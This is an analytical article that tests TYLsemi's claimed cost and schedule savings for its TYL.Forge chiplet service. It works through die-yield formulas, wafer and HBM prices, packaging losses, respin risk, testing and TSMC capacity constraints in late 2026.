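TYLsemi's example divides a 700 square millimetre monolithic chip into a 500 square millimetre compute die and four 100 square millimetre I/O chiplets. The monolithic chip and the compute die are both 3nm-class, while the I/O chiplets use an "N-1" process, one generation older. According to Tom's Hardware, TYLsemi estimates that 100,000 chips would cost $350 million in the monolithic version and $150 million in the five-die version, a saving of 57%. The company stresses that these are illustrative estimates, not actual manufacturing costs.

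### What the estimate implies

TYLsemi also gave a cost for each chip, which makes it possible to split the totals.

| | Monolithic | Five dies |
|---|---|---|
| Total for 100,000 chips | $350m | $150m |
| Cost of each chip | $3,000 | $600 |
| Cost of all the chips | $300m | $60m |
| Remainder | $50m | $90m |

If the remainder is the fixed development cost, the five-die version in TYLsemi's example costs $40 million (80%) more to develop and $240 million less to produce, so the whole saving comes from production. Yet TYLsemi partly credits lower engineering and IP licensing costs for the saving, and its main claim is that it cuts development cost by up to 50%.

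The remainder may include other costs. If both versions cost $50 million to develop, each five-die chip would cost $1,000, and the $400 on top of TYLsemi's $600 might be packaging and testing, but there would be no saving on development. If development cost half as much, $25 million, each chip would have to cost $1,250. Tom's Hardware also calls the totals "total cost of ownership", a term that often includes electricity, but it doesn't mention running costs.

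On any of these readings, the result depends on the gap between $3,000 and $600. If that gap is right, the five-die version becomes cheaper overall after about 16,700 chips, because each chip saves $2,400 towards the extra $40 million.

### From a wafer to a working die

A foundry charges for whole wafers, so the cost of a die depends on how many fit on a wafer and how many of those work. A common approximation for the number that fit is

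*n* = π*d*²/(4*A*) − π*d*/√(2*A*)

*d* is the wafer's diameter, 300 millimetres, and *A* is the area of the die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, which waste more of the wafer when the dies are large. A wafer holds about 76 dies of 700 square millimetres, 112 dies of 500 square millimetres or 640 dies of 100 square millimetres.

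Some of these will have defects. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, the yield is

*Y* = exp(−*AD*)

*D* is the number of defects per square centimetre, and *A* is now in square centimetres. Each working die then costs the wafer price divided by *n* × *Y*.

Tom's Hardware puts the price of a leading-edge wafer at about $30,000, up from about $15,000 five years ago. At that price and with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, half of the 700 square millimetre dies work, and each working die costs about $800. For the 500 square millimetre die, the yield is 61% and the cost is about $440. Four I/O chiplets from a $20,000 wafer cost about $140 together. The silicon for the five-die version therefore costs about $580, which leaves almost nothing for packaging within TYLsemi's figure of $600.

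TYLsemi's figure for the monolithic chip is much further off. A working die would cost $3,000 only if 13% of the dies on a $30,000 wafer worked, which would take 0.29 defects per square centimetre. At that density, the compute die's yield would fall to 24% and its cost would rise to about $1,140, almost twice what TYLsemi gives for the whole five-die chip, so no single defect density produces both of TYLsemi's figures.

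A more realistic yield formula doesn't help. Real defects tend to cluster, so a few dies have several while more of the others escape. Chip-makers often allow for this with the negative binomial model:

*Y* = (1 + *AD*/*α*)^−*α*

A lower *α* means more clustering, and a very high one gives almost the same result as the exponential formula. If *α* is 3 and the monolithic die costs $3,000, the compute die would cost $1,300.

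### Prices and yields in 2026

The $30,000 wafer price is too high for a 3nm chip, at least for now. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) put a 3nm wafer at around $20,000, matching the central estimate for 2024 and 2025 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Prices have since risen. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) reported an expected 15% rise, which would take the price to $23,000. 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* reported that 2nm wafers start at $30,000, a premium of 10% to 20% over 3nm, which implies $25,000 to $27,000 for 3nm. A price of $25,000 is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, though Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* reports that TSMC's prices vary by customer and volume.

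TYLsemi's customers will probably pay more. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reported that TSMC planned to raise prices for advanced processes by 5% to 10% in 2027. Customers that need more capacity for high-performance chips than they originally ordered would pay a further 10% to 15%. *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers had begun receiving notices that foundry prices would rise from the first quarter of 2027. A 3nm wafer could then cost about $31,000 for a customer that orders late.

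Defect densities are harder to find. Nvidia's B200 has two compute dies of about 800 square millimetres each, made on a 4nm-class process. In its model of the chip, Epoch AI assumes that 40% to 70% of the dies work, most likely 60%. In the exponential formula, 60% corresponds to 0.064 defects per square centimetre and 40% to 0.115. The 3nm process is newer and more complex, so its defect density may be nearer 0.115. But foundries reduce defects as they gain experience. SemiWiki describes a chart in which defect densities drop significantly as production increases on every TSMC process from 7nm to 2nm.

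The B200 can also be used to check the method. With Epoch AI's figures of $17,000 per wafer and a 60% yield, the formulas give about $437 for each compute die, or $875 for the pair. That is 14% of the total production cost in Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, which puts the logic dies' share at less than 15%.

The table applies the same method to TYLsemi's example. The late 2026 rows assume $18,500 for the older wafer, slightly above Epoch AI's central estimate for 5nm. The 30% yield in one row comes from imec's *Monolithic integration and chiplet architectures in current ASIC design*, which warns that the yield of large monolithic designs may fall below that.

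| Assumptions | 3nm wafer | Defects per cm² | Monolithic die | Five dies | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $30,000 | 0.10 | $797 | $581 | 27% |
| Late 2026, likely yield | $25,000 | 0.064 | $516 | $432 | 16% |
| Late 2026, poor yield | $25,000 | 0.115 | $738 | $528 | 28% |
| Late 2026, 30% monolithic yield | $25,000 | 0.172 | $1,100 | $667 | 39% |
| Yield needed for a $3,000 die | $30,000 | 0.289 | $3,000 | $1,309 | 56% |

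In the likely case, dividing the chip saves $84 per chip on silicon, compared with the $2,400 in TYLsemi's estimate. If the five-die version costs $40 million more to develop, it would take about 470,000 chips to recover that, even before packaging costs. At 100,000 chips, it would cost $32 million more in total than the monolithic version. If the 3nm wafer costs $31,000 and the older one $20,000, the saving rises to about $125 per chip.

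#### How the division affects the saving

The four I/O chiplets in TYLsemi's example have a surprisingly large total area of 400 square millimetres. If the 500 square millimetre die holds all the compute circuits, the monolithic chip had only 200 square millimetres for everything else. The links between the dies need only a small part of the chiplets' area. TYLsemi argues for using older processes because I/O circuits shrink very little on newer ones, so the circuits shouldn't need twice the area one generation back. If two I/O chiplets were enough, the saving in the likely case would rise from $84 to $146.

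Another problem is that TYLsemi's first I/O chiplet will use a 3nm process. Four 3nm chiplets next to a 3nm compute die would cost about $167, reducing the saving to $41. They would save more next to a 2nm compute die. If a 2nm wafer costs $30,000 and has 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the five dies would cost about $610, compared with $797 for a monolithic 2nm die of the same size.

The compute die is also an inefficient size. The reticle limit of 858 square millimetres leaves room for one 500 square millimetre die but not two, so over 40% of each exposure goes unused. The cost model in *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025) raises the cost of silicon for dies that fit the reticle badly. If lithography accounts for 30% of the wafer's cost, this adjustment reduces the $84 saving to about $50. A customer that could shrink its compute die to 429 square millimetres, in the right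 shape, could fit two in each exposure.

### What could explain the $3,000

Memory is the most obvious candidate. A Raymond James analyst estimated that Nvidia's H100 costs around $3,100 to make, including 80 gigabytes (GB) of HBM, and Epoch AI puts the H200, with 141 GB, at $3,480. TYLsemi's $3,000 is therefore realistic for a complete accelerator with a large monolithic die, an advanced package and memory. But the five-die version would need memory too, and $600 wouldn't cover much. Both figures would be plausible if the $3,000 included memory and the $600 covered only the logic dies, but the comparison would then be meaningless. TYLsemi hasn't published how it calculated them, so this is a guess.

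The $3,000 might also include a supplier's profit. Tom's Hardware calls it a "unit price" and the $600 a "cost", though the distinction may not be deliberate. A supplier that charged $3,000 for a $797 die would have a gross margin of 73%. At the same margin, it would charge about $2,190 for the five-die version, which has $581 of silicon. The total saving, including the implied development costs, would then fall from 57% to 12%.

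TYLsemi may have assumed many more defects. CATCH's default for 3nm is 0.5 defects per square centimetre, of which 70% fall where they can cause a fault. Using these values and CATCH's silicon price of $0.29 per square millimetre, the exponential formula gives a cost of about $3,130 for a 700 square millimetre die. This is the closest match to TYLsemi's figure, but under the same assumptions the five dies cost about $1,210.

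CATCH's default defect density is also hard to reconcile with the chips on the market. It would give an 800 square millimetre die a yield of about 6%, a tenth of Epoch AI's central estimate for the B200. Graening and colleagues took their defect density from an article about Intel's 18A process and their silicon prices from a 2020 article about TSMC. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, called anything below 0.5 defects per square centimetre "usually a good metric", but that rule of thumb is for judging a process and is too loose for costing a very large die.

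### Adding the package

A package with more dies has more chances to fail during assembly. If each placement succeeds 99% of the time, all five placements in a five-die package succeed about 95% of the time. A failed package usually wastes the good dies inside it, so the cost of each working package is the cost of everything in it divided by the assembly yield.

An AI accelerator with HBM usually needs an interposer whether its logic is on one die or five. Epoch AI prices TSMC's CoWoS-S packaging, which uses a silicon interposer, at $12,000 per wafer. The table assumes six 24 GB memory stacks at $15 per GB and leaves 10% of the interposer for gaps between dies. It uses the logic die costs from the likely case for late 2026.

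| | Monolithic logic die | Five logic dies |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $516 | $432 |
| Six HBM stacks | $2,160 | $2,160 |
| Advanced packaging | $425 | $505 |
| Total before assembly losses | $3,101 | $3,097 |
| Total if 99% of placements succeed | $3,327 | $3,459 |
| Total if 99.7% succeed | $3,167 | $3,201 |

The larger interposer offsets almost all of the saving on silicon, and assembly losses make the five-die version more expensive. Most of that loss is memory, because each failed package wastes $2,160 of HBM. Epoch AI puts the packaging yield of CoWoS-S at 95% to 99%, and the 99.7% assumption fits that range better. Under that assumption, the five-die version costs $34 more, about 1% of the total.

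Changes to the logic dies can save only a limited amount. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components in the last quarter of 2025, packaging 15% and logic 13%. At those shares, eliminating the cost of the logic dies would cut the component cost of an average AI chip by only 13%.

Without HBM, a monolithic processor can go into a standard package and costs about $521. A five-die version costs about $706 after assembly losses if it needs an interposer, but about $454 if it can also use a standard package. That saves $67 over the monolithic version, less the cost of extra wiring in the package's base. This suits TYLsemi's plan to start with PCIe chiplets for server processors, since a standard package can carry the chiplets' traffic.

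#### Using partly faulty dies

In the yield formulas, one defect ruins a die, but AI processors contain many copies of the same circuit, so designers can include spares. Nvidia's H100, for example, uses 132 of the 144 processor blocks on its die, so Nvidia can still sell a die with a few faulty blocks.

If 400 square millimetres of the compute circuits in TYLsemi's example can tolerate one defect, the monolithic die's yield in the likely case rises from 64% to 80% and its cost falls from $516 to $411. The combined cost of the five dies falls from $432 to $369, so splitting the chip saves $42 instead of $84. Large dies gain the most from spare circuits because they have the most defects to repair. Epoch AI's yields may already count some repaired dies, in which case the late 2026 figures partly allow for them.

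CATCH doesn't include this kind of redundancy. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) covers it for chips made of several dies. Before comparing quotes, a customer should ask whether each supplier's yield figure includes only perfect dies or every die the supplier can sell.

### What published cost models find

In *Chiplet Actuary*, Feng and Ma (2022) presented one of the first models to include the cost of development and packaging as well as silicon. They split an 800 square millimetre 5nm chip into two dies that no other product used. The split version became cheaper only when production reached about two million chips, because each new die needed its own physical design and masks, the plates whose patterns a lithography machine projects onto the wafer. They concluded that a monolithic chip is often the better choice for a single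 product unless the chip or the production volume is very large.

Feng and Ma also tested the model on AMD's processors. Dividing the processors into chiplets cut the cost of the dies by up to half, but packaging offset part of the saving and made up 30% of the cost of the 16-core version. The advantage shrank further as yields on the 7nm process improved. They found that two or three chiplets are usually enough. In an 800 square millimetre 5nm design, going from three to five, the number of dies in TYLsemi's example, saved less than another 10% by reducing losses from defects and added more overhead.

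CATCH found that splitting an 800 square millimetre processor into smaller dies made it cheaper. On 3nm, the cheapest option was nine dies of 88 square millimetres, while on the much older 40nm process it was four of 200. That result depends on the high defect density discussed earlier, and with fewer defects the cheapest option would use fewer dies. The length of the production run doesn't affect the result, because the dies are all identical and Graening and colleagues assume the same design cost however many there are. If the dies were different, each would need its own masks, so using fewer of them would make more sense for a short run.

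Graening and colleagues also modelled a case that resembles TYLsemi's business: a processor with three dies already in high-volume use and one new die. The new die was only a quarter of the silicon, but at low volumes its development cost dominated the total cost. A TYLsemi customer would be in a similar position, since the compute die is new and makes up more than half of the silicon in the company's example. Buying ready-made I/O chiplets doesn't reduce the cost of designing that die.

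### When reuse makes chiplets cheaper

SiliconANGLE reports that Gupta attributes the saving to packaging expertise and to reusing proven parts. The reuse argument is much stronger than the yield argument, and it applies best to small customers.

Suppose that developing the I/O circuits once costs *G*, that *m* products share them and that each product sells *k* chips. Sharing pays when

(*G*/*k*)(1 − 1/*m*) > *x*

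*x* is the extra cost of making each chip from several dies. The table shows the left-hand side, the development cost that sharing saves on each chip, if we assume that *G* is $40 million.

| Products sharing the I/O chiplet | 100,000 chips per product | 1 million chips per product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $200 | $20 |
| 5 | $320 | $32 |
| 10 | $360 | $36 |

In the accelerator example, *x* was between $34 and $132. At 100,000 chips per product, sharing the design between two products saves enough to cover *x*. At a million chips, sharing can never save more than $40 per chip, so it pays only if assembly goes very well and at least seven products share the design. The saving from yield, by contrast, is about the same for every chip, so it takes a large volume to repay the extra development cost.

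The supplier also has to make a profit. Four I/O chiplets cost about $123 to make in the likely case. If TYLsemi charged twice that, a customer making 100,000 accelerators would pay a markup of $123 per accelerator and up to $132 more for assembly, but would avoid $400 in development costs. That would save at least $145 per accelerator, or $14.5 million in total. If the I/O circuits would have cost $100 million to develop, a fifth of Synopsys's lower estimate for a whole AI chip, the total saving would be about $75 million. Both savings are substantial, but well below the $200 million in TYLsemi's example.

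Reuse alone is also unlikely to halve development cost. In Feng and Ma's model, much of the design cost rises with a die's area. Removing 200 of the monolithic chip's 700 square millimetres would cut that part of the cost by 29%, but the customer would still have to pay for the new package and its side of the link. The saving could be larger, since I/O contains a lot of analogue circuitry, which Graening and colleagues treat as the most labour-intensive kind to design. But it would reach 50% only if the parts TYLsemi supplies made up at least half of the original development budget.

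Customers can already license I/O designs instead of developing them, which lowers *G*. But Feng and Ma point out that a company putting a licensed design on its own die still has to repeat the physical design and check the whole chip again. A finished chiplet avoids much of that work. They suggest that most design teams, which have limited skills and volumes, may do better to combine a few excellent chiplets from specialised teams. TYLsemi's proposal is very close to this.

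The amount saved depends on how many products use the same part. Feng and Ma modelled three products containing one, two and four copies of the same 7nm chiplet, with 500,000 of each product. Compared with monolithic designs, reuse cut the cost of designing the largest product's silicon by nearly three quarters. When they combined one shared central die with two kinds of extension die in four products, reuse cut development costs by less than half, because there were more dies to design and each had fewer uses.

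Gupta's example of successful reuse is Meta, which he says designed four chips in two years. He estimates that monolithic versions would have taken at least four years. This example is about design time, not cost. Meta can also spread the cost of a chiplet over several of its own processors. A start-up with one processor can share that cost only if other companies buy the same chiplet, so before counting on a low price it should ask TYLsemi how many customers have committed to the chiplet and in what volumes.

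## Getting the design made, packaged and delivered

A customer that accepts TYLsemi's price still needs someone to turn its design into working processors. TYLsemi offers to manage everything from layout to volume production through TYL.Forge. The amount of work involved depends on what the customer provides.

### From the customer's design to finished chips

According to Tom's Hardware, customers can come to TYLsemi at several stages of a design. A customer can bring an architecture, which TYLsemi helps develop into RTL. It can bring finished RTL or a netlist, the list of logic gates and connections that software generates from RTL. Or it can bring an existing compute die, which TYLsemi combines with its own chiplets before packaging and testing the result.

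Starting from an existing die is quickest but will suit few customers. The die can connect to TYLsemi's chiplets only if it already has UCIe circuits along its edge, in the right place and for the right type of package. A die designed to work alone won't have them.

TYLsemi doesn't intend to invent the customer's core compute architecture, so a company with no chip designers would first have to license a design, for example from Oxmiq. Tom's Hardware therefore goes too far when it suggests that TYL.Forge could serve companies "without any silicon development skills".

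TYLsemi hasn't published its contract terms. The table shows how projects like this usually divide the decisions and the responsibility.

| Stage | TYLsemi's work | What the customer decides | Who usually answers for a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and RTL | Helps turn the concept into logic | What the chip must do, and how fast | Customer, if the logic is wrong |
| Layout | Places and connects the circuits, adds the link to its chiplets | The balance of speed, power and area | TYLsemi, if signals arrive late or a connection fails |
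| Tape-out | Sends the layout to TSMC | Whether to approve it | Depends on where the error began |
| Fabrication | Places and tracks the order | How many wafers to buy | TSMC, if wafers miss agreed electrical limits |
| Assembly and testing | Manages the packager and the tests | What counts as a pass | Depends on the cause |
| Qualification | Runs reliability tests | Whether to order in volume | Depends on the cause |

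The customer has the most control before it finalizes its RTL. If it changes the design after that, TYLsemi has to redo part of the layout, and the two companies need to have agreed who pays for the extra work. After tape-out, even a small correction requires new masks. A foundry normally guarantees the quality of its wafers but not that the circuit does what the customer wanted, so TYLsemi and the customer have to pay for any design error they both missed.

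Small customers will also have to accept TYLsemi's chiplets as they are. Gupta said the company could consider customisation for "a large strategic customer or hyperscaler", but it doesn't want such projects to derail its standard products.

### How long it should take

Gupta gave Tom's Hardware an estimate for each stage. He said the architecture and front-end design (the work up to finished RTL) would take about six months for a first-generation product and closer to three for a second or third generation. The table adds up his estimates in months, assuming no stages overlap.

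| Stage | Design already mature | First-generation product |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and front-end design | Done | 6 |
| Mature design to tape-out | 6–9 | 6–9 |
| Fabrication | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| Assembly, testing and qualification | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **12–16** | **18–22** |

A second-generation product that needs three months of front-end work would take 15 to 19 months. Gupta said some of that work can overlap with the layout, which would shorten the total.

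According to the article's summary, the six-to-nine-month period to tape-out "includes fabrication, assembly, testing, and qualification". But those stages come after tape-out, and Gupta counted them separately. A customer that relied on the summary would expect its chips six or seven months too early.

These totals also end at production samples and exclude volume manufacturing. Two months is tight even for samples, because a common reliability test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. That leaves little time to assemble the packages and investigate any failures.

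The schedule only partly supports TYLsemi's claim that it cuts development time by up to 50%. According to Tom's Hardware, current development cycles can take two, three or more years. A first-generation TYL.Forge chip would take 39% to 50% less time than a three-year project, but only 8% to 25% less than a two-year one.

TYLsemi can't do much to speed up manufacturing. If fabrication, assembly and testing take six months, halving a two-year project means cutting the other 18 months to six, a reduction of two thirds. Ready-made chiplets remove some of that work, but the customer's compute die still needs its own layout and checks. TYLsemi says it claims only a 50% reduction because architecture and implementation usually involve repeated rounds of changes.

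### What a failed first version adds

Gupta's schedule assumes that the first silicon is good enough for production, which recent survey results suggest is unlikely. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) included 320 people working on custom or standard chips, many of them on central processors, GPUs and AI accelerators. Only 5% reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to the company's article announcing the results, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Most of the others needed more than one manufactured version, or "spin", before production.

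The rate of first-time silicon success has been falling for years. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical average of about 30%, followed by 24% and then 14% in the 2024 study. But Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants between its 2022 and 2024 surveys, so the results of those two surveys may not be directly comparable.

The 5% figure may be a poor estimate of the chance that a TYL.Forge project will succeed first time. If all 320 people answered the question, 5% is only 16 of them. Siemens EDA sells software for checking designs, so it benefits when companies worry about errors. A first version that needs changes may also still work well enough for the customer to start writing software on it.

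Even so, TYLsemi's customers probably face more risk than average. Harry Foster, who runs the survey, found in Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that the decline was especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, the kind TYLsemi hopes to attract.

A new version, or respin, repeats the whole factory stage. Each respin adds eight to ten months if engineers need two to three months to find and fix the fault (an assumption), fabrication takes four to five months, and assembly and testing take two.

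| Months to production samples | No respin | One respin | Two respins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design already mature | 12–16 | 20–26 | 28–36 |
| First-generation product | 18–22 | 26–32 | 34–42 |

One respin therefore pushes a first-generation product past two years. Tom's Hardware says current projects take two or three years. If that estimate already includes respins, TYLsemi is comparing its best case with other companies' typical case.

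The delay can be shorter if fixing the fault only requires changing the wiring. The foundry builds the transistors first and adds the wiring in layers on top. A customer can pay the foundry to hold back some wafers before the wiring stage, then finish them with the corrected pattern.

Chiplets also let a customer whose compute die fails replace only that die and keep the I/O chiplets. But Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that a product can fail even after every block has passed its own checks, because hardware, software and power can interact in ways that appear only under real conditions. TYLsemi's tests of its I/O chiplet can't rule out such a fault in a package with a new compute die.

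### Testing dies before assembly

In the cost example, the likely yields for late 2026 are 73% for compute dies and 94% for I/O chiplets. If a packager combined one untested compute die with four untested I/O chiplets, all five would work in only 56% of packages. The other 44% would be wasted, along with their HBM.

Faults in the packaging itself are much rarer. TSMC's CoWoS yields have passed 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026).

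Testing doesn't catch every bad die. If *Y* is the yield and *c* is the share of bad dies that the test catches, the share of bad dies among those that pass is

*b* = (1 − *Y*)(1 − *c*) / [*Y* + (1 − *Y*)(1 − *c*)]

The table applies this to the five dies, on the assumption that one bad die wastes the entire package. It includes only faults in the logic dies.

| Bad dies the test catches | Packages with a bad die | Average waste per package |
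|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | About $1,300 |
| 95% | 3.1% | $97 |
| 99% | 0.6% | $20 |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | $2 |

Improving the test from 95% to 99% would save about $77 per package, or $7.7 million over 100,000 packages. That would pay for a lot of testing time, but some faults are hard to find at this stage no matter how long the test runs.

Before assembly, a tester touches the die's contacts with fine probes. The contacts on a die for an advanced package are too close together to probe easily, so engineers often add a few larger pads for the probes and test the rest indirectly. A UCIe link isn't connected to another die yet, so engineers can loop its output back to its input, which checks the circuits but not the package wiring. A bare die is also hard to cool well enough to run at full power.

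A die that passes narrowly may meet its speed target on the tester but miss it in a package, where neighbouring dies make it hotter and its supply voltage dips. Evelyn Landman of proteanTecs says pass-or-fail tests "simply cannot reveal" some of these interactions. Her company sells monitoring circuits for chips, so it has an interest in the claim, but the limits it describes are real. It lists temperature differences across the package, electrical noise and mechanical stress among the causes in Design & Reuse's *proteanTecs Unveils Advanced Packaging Solutions*.

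### Finding a fault in the finished package

Once the dies are in a package, engineers can no longer probe most of the connections directly, so they usually start by having each die run its built-in tests. They then check the links between dies and finally run real software at full power. X-rays can reveal a broken or misplaced connection. If each die passes alone but the package fails under load, the cause is probably heat, power or timing between dies.

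Measurements from inside the dies make this easier. proteanTecs puts small monitoring circuits in each die and compares their readings before and after assembly. If a circuit's timing margin shrinks after packaging, something about the package has changed its behaviour, even if the circuit still passes its tests. The monitors can also keep taking readings after a customer installs the processor. But they have to be in the design before tape-out, and monitoring only one die in a package gives an incomplete picture.

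TYLsemi would have an advantage here if it handled the compute die's layout, because it could put compatible monitors in every die except the memory. It hasn't said whether it will.

Testing can also delay delivery. TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that testers were in short supply because some customers' products now need more of them. The two months Gupta gives for assembly and testing depend on getting time on testers.

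### Who pays when the dies come from several firms

Suppose a processor works for an hour and then starts returning wrong answers. The compute die may have too little timing margin, or the power chiplet may let the voltage dip. Heat from the I/O chiplet may have slowed a circuit beside it. All the suppliers can produce accurate test results showing that their dies met their specifications.

This problem grows when companies buy dies on an open market. According to an industry announcement reprinted by TechPowerUp, a chiplet designer's decisions affect packaging, testing and software work that separate organisations will handle. The announcement describes standard design kits from JEDEC, which sets memory and packaging standards, that let sellers give buyers assembly and test information in machine-readable form. Sharing this information helps companies find the cause, but it doesn't determine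 who pays.

The prices make that harder to settle. In the cost example, a customer might pay about $62 for an I/O chiplet that goes into a package with around $3,100 of parts. If the chiplet is faulty and its supplier refunds only the purchase price, the customer recovers 2% of its loss. A supplier that agreed to replace the whole package would need to charge far more for each chiplet, or be very confident in its tests.

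TYL.Forge simplifies this by giving the customer one company to complain to. But if the customer supplies the RTL, TYLsemi can argue that the RTL is at fault, and the memory maker and TSMC will have their own contracts. Before assembly, the customer needs to agree which tests will determine fault, who may see the data and who replaces HBM lost in a failed package.

### Wafers, packaging and memory in late 2026

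A good design and a clear contract still don't guarantee manufacturing capacity. TSMC's 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS capacity remained in short supply in September. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said Nvidia and Apple still dominated the allocation. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had gained more 3nm capacity after Amazon expanded its AI chip tape-outs. A company with new designs can therefore gain capacity, but Amazon is also one of the largest buyers in the industry.

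Even Nvidia, one of the companies at the front of the queue, was still facing shortages in July, as Chen reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects AMD's use of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall, according to Yang (2026) in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*. That would move capacity from one very large customer to another.

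In October, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large, and he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC is adding capacity quickly, though. The dates for the 3nm factories come from the transcript in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).

| New capacity | Expected timing |
|---|---|
| 3nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
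| 3nm factory in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Another 3nm factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| 3nm factory in Japan | 2028 |
| CoWoS at 130,000 wafers a month | End of 2026 |
| CoWoS at 200,000 or more a month | 2027 |
| CoWoS at 260,000 a month | 2028 |

The CoWoS figures for 2026 and 2028 come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which forecasts that packaging will remain a bottleneck until at least 2028. The 2027 figure is market talk that Chen reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

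TSMC doesn't publish how long a new customer has to wait. Chen says TSMC waits at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, but that doesn't show how long a customer waits for chips. Gupta's four to five months in the factory presumably start when TSMC begins work on the wafers. If a customer first had to wait six months for a place in the queue, a mature design would take 18 to 22 months instead of 12 to 16.

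Older processes offer only limited relief from the shortage. TSMC is converting some of its 5nm equipment to make 3nm wafers, which leaves less 5nm capacity for I/O chiplets. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports that other foundries and packagers have also raised their prices as the shortage has spread.

#### The memory shortage

HBM supply is harder to assess because memory makers negotiate it privately with their customers. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. An analyst on TSMC's October call listed HBM among the constraints on AI systems. In July, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. A margin that high suggests buyers have little bargaining power.

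A customer making 100,000 of the accelerators in the cost example would need 600,000 HBM stacks, costing $216 million. The customer may have to arrange this supply itself, as Broadcom's custom-chip customers do.

#### What a small buyer can get

A small buyer's order is tiny by TSMC's standards. At the likely yield, 100,000 compute dies take about 1,230 wafers. At $25,000 per wafer, the order would cost $31 million, or about 0.2% of what TSMC earned from 3nm wafers in the third quarter of 2026. Packaging the dies would take roughly 4,200 CoWoS wafers, about 3% of one month's output at the end of the year.

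TSMC could fit in an order of that size, but it has little reason to put it ahead of a large customer's. Wei said that TSMC assumes its customers' combined forecasts are too high, and checks whether their data centres are making progress so that its chips don't end up in storage. Large customers can also show TSMC several years of product plans. A start-up with one design and no data centre has much less to show. But Wei also said there were "a lot of new players in the AI industry" among TSMC's growing customers, so newcomers can get chips made there.

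Smaller companies often reach TSMC through an intermediary that combines their orders. TSMC formally runs this as its Value Chain Aggregator programme, and TSMC's *Alphawave Semi, Custom Silicon* lists the founders' former business as a member. TYLsemi hasn't said whether it has joined the programme or reserved any capacity.

The timing may help, because TYLsemi expects its customers' processors to reach the market in 2029 or 2030, after most of the new factories are due to open. For now it needs only enough capacity for its own samples and its customers' prototypes. But Wei expects demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, so the new capacity could fill up too.

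### Packaging somewhere else

TYLsemi will start with TSMC's manufacturing and packaging, and may add Intel, ASE or Amkor later. Intel's EMIB joins neighbouring dies with silicon bridges, and its Foveros stacks dies vertically. Gupta also mentioned Amkor's new packaging capacity in Arizona.

TSMC seems unlikely to object. Wei told analysts that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed EMIB-T, a newer version of Intel's technology. If Intel packages more chips, customers can buy more wafers from TSMC, whose business is mostly wafers.

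A customer can't easily switch packagers at the last moment, though. The layout of a die's contacts has to suit the package, so a die designed for a CoWoS interposer may need changes before it can sit over an EMIB bridge. TYLsemi would face the same problem with its I/O chiplets and might have to make a different version for each type of package. It has to design for both types before tape-out if it wants to be able to switch.

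Outside packagers are also busy. They were expanding in July while TSMC's CoWoS capacity remained "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and large cloud companies are already looking for capacity at Amkor and at UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. A small buyer that turns to these suppliers instead of TSMC may still have to wait behind the same companies.

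A server processor without HBM has the best chance of avoiding the worst shortages, because it can use a standard package, which more companies can assemble. The customer would still need leading-edge wafers and ordinary server memory.

### What "supply-chain ownership" can mean

TYLsemi's promise of "supply-chain ownership" could mean only that it places orders, follows them up and tells the customer about delays. That is useful to a company without an operations team, but it doesn't give the company's orders priority with suppliers. Gupta expects many buyers of individual chiplets to ask for help with packaging and testing too.

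A stronger promise would be to reserve capacity, buy materials in advance and compensate the customer for late delivery. TYLsemi doesn't have the money to do much of this by itself. In the cost example, the logic dies for 100,000 accelerators cost $43 million, the same amount TYLsemi raised in July. Packaging and HBM bring the total to about $310 million. The customer would have to pay in advance, or TYLsemi would need a lender or a much larger partner.

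TYLsemi can offer a more secure supply of its own chiplets. If several customers use the same I/O chiplet, it can keep tested dies in stock and send them to whichever customer is ready first, so a delay at one frees parts for another. It can't do this with compute dies, because each works for only one customer. Spare I/O chiplets also don't help a customer who is waiting for HBM.

Customers should therefore ask how many wafers and how much packaging capacity TYLsemi has secured, from which dates, and what compensation they would receive for late delivery. They should also ask whether the reservation belongs to them or to TYLsemi, because if it belongs to TYLsemi, the company could give their place to a larger customer. If the processor needs HBM, it is safest to have a memory contract before paying for the tape-out.

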